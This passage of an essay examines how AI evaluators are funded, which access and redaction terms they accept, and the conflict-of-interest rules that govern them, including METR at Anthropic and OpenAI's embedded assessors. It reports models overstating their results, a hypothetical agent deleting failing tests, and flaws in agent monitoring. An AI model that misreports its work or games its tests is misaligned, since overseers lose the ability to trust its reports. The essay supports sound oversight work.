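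Epoch AI still works for OpenAI but now discloses that work. Its *Funders* lists two OpenAI projects in 2026, an audit of FrontierMath's data and work on the program that verifies solutions to a newer problem set called Open Problems. The newer problems are unsolved, so a sponsor can't obtain an answer key. The verifier could still help a company train its models, so the terms of access to it also matter.

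Epoch also promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. This is an improvement, because the contract that caused the trouble would have broken that promise. But readers still can't tell how much Epoch depends on OpenAI, because it publishes no amounts for company work and may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. It does publish amounts for nearly all the large donations it receives. These total about $50 million, of which about $48 million came from Coefficient Giving.

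This suggests that Epoch could afford to lose OpenAI as a client, although company work may be a larger share of its income than outsiders realise. Epoch charges at least as much as industry consultants do and uses any profit mainly to subsidise its public research. It also holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, which gives it another small interest in the industry's success.

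In October 2026 Epoch published another result that reflected badly on OpenAI. It also reflected badly on Anthropic, for which Epoch had run a small pilot in 2024. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

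Epoch published this in a year when it was also doing paid work for OpenAI, so the relationship did not prevent criticism. This is only a moderate test of Epoch's independence, because companies facing calls to ban AI that improves itself might welcome evidence that their models are not very good at it. The finding about overstated write-ups would probably be less welcome, because customers who use a model for research need to know whether its reports are accurate.

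### Centres and grants

A company that funds a centre usually does not choose its individual studies. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation both fund the Youth AI Safety Institute. The foundation is a charity, but it controls OpenAI and held about 26 percent of the company after the restructuring of October 2025. If a report on teenagers and ChatGPT reduced OpenAI's value, the foundation's stake would lose value too.

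Funding from two competitors offers some protection, because a finding that hurts one may not bother the other. But a finding that chatbots in general are bad for teenagers could hurt both. Before relying on such an institute, a reader should find out whether the funders appoint any of its board, how far in advance they pay, and whether they see reports before the public does.

A company that selects which grants to fund also chooses the questions. In 2024 Anthropic offered to pay outside developers for tests that "effectively measure advanced capabilities in AI models", according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*. Such tests can be valuable, and a lab may know better than anyone which ones are missing, but industrial selection is a risk here too. If Anthropic paid for ten tests of whether models can help make biological weapons and none of whether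 they make customers emotionally dependent, the public would learn nothing about dependence from them.

The AI Safety Fund was meant to put some distance between AI companies and the researchers they fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropic donors, including Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt. The fund would mainly support the development of new ways to test models. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, would manage it, advised by a committee of outside experts, people from AI companies and experienced grantmakers.

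The Meridian Institute, which managed the fund, closed in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. The companies' own association now manages grants for research on the companies' products. It may select grants just as fairly, but the fund has lost its outside manager, the feature that most distinguished it from grants the companies make themselves. A fund meant to be independent needs a rule, written before the first grant, about who takes over if its manager closes.

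Even with independent selection, the right to publish depends on each grant agreement, just as it depends on the contract when a company funds university research. If a project needs access to a member company's unreleased model, that company may add its own conditions, which could matter more than the fund's promises.

The fund, which was designed to limit the companies' control, is also small so far. Its original $10 million is a twentieth of what Anthropic expects to spend each year, on average, under the Accenture plan, which the companies control.

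### Money the company cannot withdraw

The usual remedy is to pay evaluators from money that the evaluated company can't take back. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to explore such payment models urgently, along with standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. The signatories of the open letter want evaluators to be confident that they will keep their funding after an unflattering report.

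**Pooled funds.** Suppose five labs, including Norvane, each put $20 million a year into a fund, and the fund pays the five researchers $2 million a year. The researchers then report that Norvane's model deletes failing tests, and Norvane leaves the fund. If the fund cuts every grant by a fifth, the researchers lose $400,000 a year. They would have lost all $2 million if Norvane had been paying them directly.

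The calculation assumes that the other four labs stay. They might also leave if they expect to be criticised next, and labs that remain could press the fund to choose gentler evaluators. Collecting contributions three years in advance would help protect the fund against departures. To resist pressure over the choice of evaluators, the fund's managers need to be independent of all the labs, which is difficult in such a small field. People move between labs, funders and evaluators. Bak-Coleman describes the career of Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran an AI programme at Longview Philanthropy and now leads Guidelight, one of the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. This is a sensible way to acquire expertise, but a selection committee made up entirely of people with similar careers might overlook the same problems.

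The best evidence for pooled payment comes from pollution inspections in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with factories in Gujarat that had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, the factories chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for dust and soot, when the true figure was 59 percent.

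For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories later reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the pool. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much, since an auditor who expects a check has a reason to be accurate. Repeat measurements are easier to arrange for soot than for AI, because two competent evaluators can disagree about how dangerous a model is. But a central fund could assign evaluators to companies and pay a second group to repeat some of the tests, which would probably protect findings better than central funding alone.

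The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with about £15 million. Its backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. A public body manages the grants, so a company can support the work without choosing the projects. The project pays for research on how to control AI systems, but not for inspections of the companies that contribute.

**Fees on regulated firms.** The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has charged compulsory fees to the companies it regulates for decades. Congress sets the commission's budget, and the commission must recover nearly all of it through these fees. Owners pay roughly $5 million a year for each operating reactor, plus about $300 an hour for inspections and licensing work. The commission stations inspectors at each plant, which is the model many people have in mind for embedded AI evaluators. It normally moves them after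 seven years at most so that they don't become too close to the plant's staff.

A nuclear plant's owner can't reduce an inspector's salary by refusing to pay, because the fee is a legal debt. But compulsory fees don't remove every reason to be lenient with a company. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year for an inspection, then let it run until February. Workers later found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. The commission's inspector general concluded that the delay was strongly influenced by the commission's desire to save the owner money.

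An AI levy could be a small share of revenue. If the regulated companies had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.2 percent would raise $200 million a year, the same as Anthropic's expected average annual spending under the Accenture plan. But few companies would pay it, because the United States has only a handful of frontier labs, compared with more than 90 nuclear reactors. If Norvane earned 40 percent of the industry's revenue, it would pay 40 percent of the levy, and the regulator would have to plan for losing that money if Norvane failed or moved abroad. Building up a reserve in the first few years would reduce this risk.

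**Compulsory audits.** Illinois has gone further than other states, but with audits rather than a levy. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the state's new law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. This creates steady demand for auditors, who could risk losing one client if others needed them. But if each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the law will recreate Gujarat's normal system. Illinois could reduce that risk by appointing the auditors itself, or by requiring companies to keep the same auditor for several years unless the state approves a change.

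Brundage and colleagues also recommend a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board after Enron's collapse, and fees on listed companies and stockbrokers pay for most of its work. Listed companies still hire their own auditors, but the board can fine those auditors or ban them from auditing listed companies. A similar body for AI would give auditors a reason not to go easy on the companies that hire them.

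If a government employs evaluators and pays them from taxes, AI labs can't cut their budget, but a new administration can. In March 2025, two months after President Trump returned to office, Wired reported that the US AI Safety Institute's research partners had received new instructions, which removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority.

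In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that national security had been used for too long as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center's new duties included assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In September it reported that, in its tests, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones.

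Those results may well be right, and none of this shows that the center suppressed a finding about an American company. But within months of an election, the government had changed what its evaluators were supposed to look for. A report that embarrassed DeepSeek suited the administration's aims, so it is weak evidence of what would happen to a report that embarrassed an American lab the administration wanted to help.

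An evaluator can limit this risk by taking public money for only part of its budget. If the five researchers received $1 million a year from a levy and $1 million from foundations, a hostile government could halve their budget but couldn't close them down. A reserve of $500,000 would cover the lost half for six months while they looked for other funding, and the foundations would still be paying for someone to defend the paper about Norvane.

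## Access agreements and the right to publish

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies can still need their help. METR takes no payment from the labs it assesses, but it acknowledges on its website that AI companies have given it access and free tokens (the small pieces of text by which companies measure and charge for model use). It uses these for evaluations, research and engineering. A lab that disliked a report could withdraw both.

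Access is harder to replace than money. If a foundation stops funding the five researchers who test Norvane's coding agent, another foundation might fund them, but nobody else can provide Norvane's unreleased model if the company withdraws access.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only send the model prompts and read its responses. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, evaluators can examine everything inside the model and retrain it for their tests. Once a model is on sale, anyone can buy a version of black-box access, but the commercial product's safeguards and usage limits can hide what the underlying model can do,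 and tests at that stage come too late to warn anyone before the launch.

Evaluators also need time and information. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rushed evaluator can miss a dangerous ability or mistake a flaw in its own test for one. The company's internal records can help it distinguish a flawed test from a real danger, but sometimes only an employee can explain what a record means or why the company never measured something.

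No general rule requires labs to give outsiders access. Brundage and colleagues say that outside access depends on the developer's discretion, and that Google DeepMind often mentions third-party assessments without naming the assessors. Readers then can't ask those assessors what terms they accepted.

### Two precedents from Facebook

Social media researchers had the same problem years earlier. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising on Facebook through a browser extension that volunteers installed to record the adverts they were shown. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021. This also cut them off from Facebook's official tools for studying adverts and popular posts.

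Facebook said that the extension broke its rules on automated data collection, and that a Federal Trade Commission order required it to protect users' privacy. A senior commission official replied publicly that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had also reviewed the extension and found that it respected volunteers' privacy. Facebook may still have worried about privacy, but the order was a weak legal justification.

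The extension ran in volunteers' browsers, so Facebook had less control over it than over its official data. But Facebook could still punish the researchers for using the extension by cutting off their access to the official data. An AI evaluator could face the same risk if it tested a company's public product without permission while relying on that company for access to unreleased models.

Facebook (now Meta) worked with outside academics on a large study of how its platforms affected voters in the 2020 US election. The academics took no pay from the company and had the final say over the papers they led. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. Writing in *Science* in 2023, he judged the research rigorous, but described the academics' position as "independence by permission" and didn't think future collaborations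 should copy the arrangement.

Meta's staff handled the raw data and knew what the company had collected, and the academics relied on them to learn what data they could request. A researcher can have full control over a paper and still not know that a better dataset exists. Wagner's account is unusually useful because he could observe the collaboration without needing its papers to succeed, a role that rarely exists in AI evaluations.

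### What the agreement should settle

In September 2026, AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter whose signatories set out five minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. The letter is the closest thing to a common standard for these arrangements. It is not binding, though some evaluators have begun to adopt AEF-1, a more detailed standard that the signatories recommend.

An agreement first has to specify what the evaluators will study and which models, records and staff they can use. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments inside the company, except when that would expose the data of customers or other outsiders. A narrow scope can prevent an adverse finding without any censorship. Suppose Norvane lets the five researchers test its agent only on short tasks, but the agent deletes failing tests only on long ones.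 The researchers would honestly report that they had found nothing. The agreement should let them list every question they asked to study but couldn't.

Norvane might also ask to approve the report. However the request is worded, this would give it a veto, which conflicts with the full editorial control that the signatories want evaluators to keep. A company can also block publication by never replying to a draft, so the agreement should let the researchers publish if they have heard nothing after, say, 30 days.

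The clause that sets the grounds for redaction needs more care than any other. The signatories would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. A right to remove any non-public information is much broader. It would let Norvane redact the finding that its agent deletes tests in 4 percent of its tasks, because that finding is non-public until it is published. The agreement should say that the company can't remove a conclusion.

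Even the signatories' list gives a lab wide discretion, because almost anything about how it trains its models could count as intellectual property. The word "critical" is supposed to limit this, but the letter doesn't name anyone to decide which interests are critical. Norvane and the researchers could appoint an outside lawyer to read both versions and settle disputes within a fortnight.

The signatories also want the redaction process to be time-limited. This could mean that the company must finish its review by a deadline, or that the redactions eventually expire. A good agreement would require both. A training method that gives Norvane an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year, which would leave little commercial reason to keep the evidence about it secret. The researchers could publish the full version after twelve months, except for passages that Norvane can show are still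 sensitive.

If Norvane removes something, the researchers need the right to say so, describe what kind of information is missing, and explain whether their conclusions depend on it. Readers can then decide how far to trust the rest. This right may also discourage unnecessary redactions, since a company that removes too much will look secretive.

Contact with the board is useful when the public version of a report leaves out the evidence. The signatories want evaluators to be able to communicate promptly with directors, without managers filtering what they say. Norvane's directors could read the whole report without putting trade secrets at risk, and could delay the launch. But they might also want to launch on time, as the managers do, so a private warning to them is no substitute for publication.

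Norvane will certainly want a way to end the agreement, since a company is unlikely to give outsiders permanent access to its systems. The agreement can still require notice before it ends and let the researchers finish a report on what they have already seen. The signatories also ask for reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. But a contract of this kind can't make Norvane invite the same researchers back.

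The central terms could fit into one paragraph:

> Norvane may ask the Evaluators to remove a passage only if it would reveal a trade secret, personal or customer data, or information that would help an attacker. It must ask within 30 days of receiving the draft. It may not remove a conclusion. The Evaluators may state what kind of information Norvane removed and whether their conclusions depend on it. If either party ends this Agreement, these terms continue to apply, and the Evaluators may publish the date their access ended and any reason Norvane gave.

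### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best-documented test of such terms. METR set out to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because a company that improves its models faster has less time to notice and fix their dangers.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. The project took about 28 person-weeks, which is little time to understand research at a company with thousands of employees.

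METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 percent of the acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. It also found that AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

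The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

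METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of forecasts and of the bottlenecks that might slow research down. METR based its estimate partly on this evidence, so a sceptical reader who sees only the published numbers could decide that not much has changed.

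The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Another group of experts might have reached a different estimate from the same evidence, so readers lose more by having only METR's summary of the redacted parts.

METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely, and say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended significantly on it. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The public therefore knows roughly what evidence is missing, but not what it would have shown. METR admitted that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

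Anthropic also narrowed the scope midway through by dropping a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR hadn't reached any conclusion on this, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding. But Anthropic presumably already knew the figures and could guess what METR would conclude from them. METR disclosed the change, which at least keeps readers from assuming the check was done.

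A year earlier, METR (2025) reviewed a different set of redactions, in Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR found that Anthropic's reasons justified the redactions in the public version on balance, and that the report marked them accurately. Evaluators who have seen both versions of any redacted report can tell readers whether the redactions are justified and accurately marked. They should have an explicit right to do so, including when they think the redactions are unjustified.

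### What Anthropic told the public

METR's access also let it compare a public statement with a private one. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A confidential version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall figure was above two.

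METR used figures from the confidential version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 for one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Anthropic's public statement of "less than two" was accurate, but someone who had seen only the public version could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and would have had no reason to question the statement. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the longer assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the threshold.

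This was an adverse finding, since METR told the public that Anthropic's description of its own risk had left out something important. Anthropic could have redacted the private figures but didn't. That makes it less likely that the company removed the other evidence simply to avoid embarrassment, though it may still have done so for particular passages.

### The committee's request

Anthropic said it gave METR access to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about the company's systems. It explained the redactions by saying that the information could help other AI developers move faster. This is believable, because the redacted evidence covered which research methods are working best at Anthropic and what is slowing the company down, and a rival would like to know both. Publishing it could also speed up the race that METR was worried about, which is a safety argument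 for the redactions.

The same argument is very convenient for a company that wants to protect its lead. Either motive would lead Anthropic to remove the same passages, so readers can't tell from the redactions which one mattered more.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. White (2026) said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information because it was highly commercially sensitive. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

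White didn't discuss whether members could read the report in private. The letter's reasons apply well to publishing a trade secret, but less well to showing it to a few legislators. Anthropic may worry about leaks, or about having to do the same for every other parliament. But secrecy alone can't explain why no other outsider should see the evidence, because METR's staff had already seen it under an agreement.

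In the United States, Congress could demand the documents. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks the report was worth having on these terms.

That is a reasonable view of a first assessment. A company asked to reveal everything might have refused, and the public would know less. But the redactions will be harder to defend if later assessments have just as many, because by then the evidence from 2026 will be old. Anthropic could show that it means to revisit the trade-off by releasing that evidence once it is no longer useful to competitors.

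### Evidence or a verdict

Some people at METR had worried about this kind of report before it appeared. Ajeya Cotra, who works there but was giving a personal view, argued in September that outside investigators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that readers will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they shouldn't also have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions.

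Cotra gives three reasons. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is awkward and legally risky. Outside scientists, who gain less from rapid progress than company employees, can join the argument only if they have the evidence. And a detailed report lets others judge the evaluator. If all evaluators published only a verdict, a company could hire a friendly one and few people would notice.

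Cotra cites METR and Redwood Research's six-day investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face as her example of good practice. She thinks a careful reader of their report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. METR had eleven weeks and much deeper access at Anthropic, yet readers have to take far more on trust.

This tradeoff between access and publication may be common. When evaluators are given more access, more of what they learn is secret, so they can share less of it. An arrangement's value therefore depends on what evaluators can publish as well as what they can see. The five researchers might reasonably accept fewer of Norvane's records if they could publish all of them.

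### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to embed evaluators and give them access like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations work within agreed scopes and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

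Apollo's terms, reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will look for signs that training rewarded such behaviour, that models show it in tests or internal use, and that OpenAI could miss the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

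The rule against removing a finding because it is unfavourable will be difficult to enforce, because OpenAI is unlikely to give that as its reason. If an embarrassing passage also contains confidential information, as many will, OpenAI can cite that instead. Apollo's right to describe the effect of a redaction is probably more useful.

Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has a fair reason for this condition, because an engineer speaking informally may be wrong or may be describing another team's work. But it gives OpenAI considerable control over which employee statements Apollo can publish.

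Suppose Norvane had the same clause, and an engineer told the five researchers that managers had known about the deleted tests since June. If no document confirmed this, Norvane could decline to attest to it. The researchers could report that Norvane had declined an attestation and explain how that limited their conclusions, but they couldn't repeat what the engineer told them. They should therefore ask early for the emails or test logs that would confirm it. Employees might also speak less freely if they knew the company would see their statements and decide whether to endorse them.

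METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can use intermediate versions of the model, records of its attempts and OpenAI's monitoring records. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second test of the system that monitors its agents. The first assessment should reveal a good deal about one very important run, but it doesn't cover problems that appear only in smaller runs.

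Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will produce findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers to use in improving safety. It will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is not an independent check in the way that Apollo's reports might be.

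Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but argues that they fall short of the promise Altman made in September. OpenAI didn't mention that promise and presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. An assessor who can see only the records chosen for an agreed project is much less likely to find something unexpected than an employee who can look around.

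### The silent exit

Both sets of terms are better than those METR accepted for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. For that pilot, METR assessed several AI companies and combined the results in one public report, which the companies had no right to approve. In the report, METR describes this as a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

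Any company could leave METR's pilot, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have told readers that it had left. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the redactions were highly relevant. METR acknowledged that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

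A company's unreported withdrawal can distort a report even if every sentence is true. Suppose five companies join, and evaluators find serious problems at two of them. If one of those two leaves, the report shows serious problems at one company in four, or 25 percent, when the real figure was 40 percent. Readers can't correct for this because they don't know that anyone left. Unpublished drug trials create the same problem in medicine. METR could largely avoid it by letting companies withdraw only before the tests begin.

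| Arrangement | Can the company stop the report? | What can it remove? | Can the evaluators say so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report* | No, but it could leave silently | Any non-public information about itself | METR did so only for highly relevant redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | No | Any non-public information | Yes, and whether findings depend on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | No | Confidential information, and staff statements that nobody confirms | Yes, and how it affects the conclusions |

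The terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI protect against redaction slightly better than METR's did at Anthropic, because OpenAI has accepted a limit on its reasons for redacting. But Anthropic's arrangement has led to published findings, and OpenAI's has not yet been tested by an unfavourable report from Apollo.

### Whether revocable access is a check

By signing these agreements, METR and Apollo have in effect judged that access is worth the restrictions. In the post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges argues instead that access a company can revoke can't act as a check on that company.

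METR's published work supports its choice to accept some restrictions in exchange for access. If it had refused all restrictions, it would have had only the public statement, and couldn't have found the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring system or learned that Anthropic's private estimate was so close to two.

METR has also criticised Anthropic and kept its access. In May 2026 it published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how people used its model, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, such as its own tests.

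Anthropic was expected to revise the report in response, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one. This is good practice because if METR had released only the updated review, Anthropic could have fixed the mistakes without the public learning of them. METR's staff began work inside the company three months later, so the criticism didn't end the relationship.

The criticism was fairly mild, though, because METR disputed the argument but accepted the conclusion. No one knows what Anthropic would do if METR reported that a model already on sale was too dangerous to use, a finding that could cost Anthropic billions of dollars. METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. That possibility puts pressure on METR even if no company ever makes a threat.

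SE Gyges is right about the most serious cases. A listed company can dismiss its financial auditor, but it has to find another and explain the change to its investors. A lab that ends a voluntary evaluation may face only some bad publicity. So METR is better described as a source of evidence about Anthropic than as a check on it. That evidence is still valuable, even though Anthropic could have withheld it.

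Evaluators can give a company more reason not to revoke their access. If METR promised to publish an assessment every six months, people would notice if one didn't appear. Several evaluators could also agree not to replace a group that a lab had dismissed for an unwelcome report, though this would take some discipline, since they all want access. Legal duties would help more. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice.

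### What companies do with the findings

A check also needs somebody to act on the result. A Harvard team of Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence that this happens in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports, covering March 2023 to August 2026, from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

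The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 of those met stricter criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if it was proportionate and the company had documented it publicly and credited the finding.

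They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86 percent). Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

These figures probably understate how often companies act. A lab that fixes a weakness quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, counts as having done nothing. It may have good reasons for keeping quiet, because announcing a new safeguard can help people get around it. Some of the findings may also have concerned problems the company had already found. The study claims only to measure public evidence of a response. Casper also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, so he had already taken a side on how companies should treat evaluators, but the counting rules are clear enough for others to repeat the work.

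Even if companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, 77 significant findings would have had no response, and nobody outside the companies could tell which ones. METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system during a three-week exercise in the summer of 2026. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

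Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal rules for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. An access agreement can include some of these before any law requires them. Norvane could promise to answer each finding in writing within 60 days and let the five researchers test the agent again after any repair. The researchers could then publish how often the agent deleted failing tests before and after the repair. Norvane would benefit from having outsiders confirm a fall from 4 percent to 0.1 percent, while customers would know the repair hadn't worked if the rate stayed at 4 percent.

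## Conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators

An access agreement restrains the company, but the evaluators may have personal ties to it. They may own the company's shares, be married to one of its engineers or hope to work there. Each of these is a conflict of interest, which is a tie that could bias a judgement or that a reasonable outsider would think could. Many people with such ties judge fairly, but readers can't tell which ones do.

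### Disclosure, recusal and prohibition

An evaluator who discloses a tie keeps working, so the team loses no expertise. But the tie remains, and readers have to guess how much it matters. Disclosure can even make advice worse. In an experiment that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

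Recusal removes a person with a conflict from the work it affects. It works well when only one person has the conflict and someone else can take their place, but less well for senior people, whose work touches almost everything. Matt Clifford was chair of ARIA, a British government research agency, when he took a job at Anthropic. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safeguards for managing the conflict lasted five days before he resigned as chair. Members of Parliament wanted to know how the arrangement had been cleared.

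A conflict-of-interest rule can ban the tie itself, for example by forbidding evaluators to own shares in the companies they assess. Readers then don't have to discount the findings because of that tie. But a ban only works for ties that somebody can list and check, and it can exclude people the team needs.

These tools do little about conflicts that arise from evaluators' beliefs. Kalkar and colleagues think that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. An evaluator who has warned for years that AI will cause a catastrophe could lose credibility if a model turns out to be safe, and disclosing shareholdings wouldn't reveal that conflict.

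### What AEF-1 requires

The main shared standard is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR contributed to the standard. Evaluators therefore wrote their own rules, which is common in a young profession but is a good reason to look at where the rules are lenient.

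| Subject | What AEF-1 requires |
|---|---|
| Control by the evaluated company (2.2) | The company must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator |
| Conflict policy (2.3) | The evaluator must publish a policy and follow it |
| Conflicts in general (2.4) | The evaluator must clearly disclose any that are relevant to the evaluation |
| Equity held by a competitor (2.4) | Disclosure |
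| Direct equity held by staff, spouses or dependants (2.4) | Disclosure |
| Staff who also work for the company or a direct competitor (2.4) | Disclosure |

Direct equity means shares in one particular company, as opposed to a small stake held through a diversified fund.

AEF-1 disqualifies evaluators controlled by the company they evaluate, but requirement 2.4 allows an evaluator to have a conflict of interest if the report discloses it. A report could meet requirement 2.4 even if everyone who worked on it owned shares in the company, as long as it disclosed all of those shareholdings.

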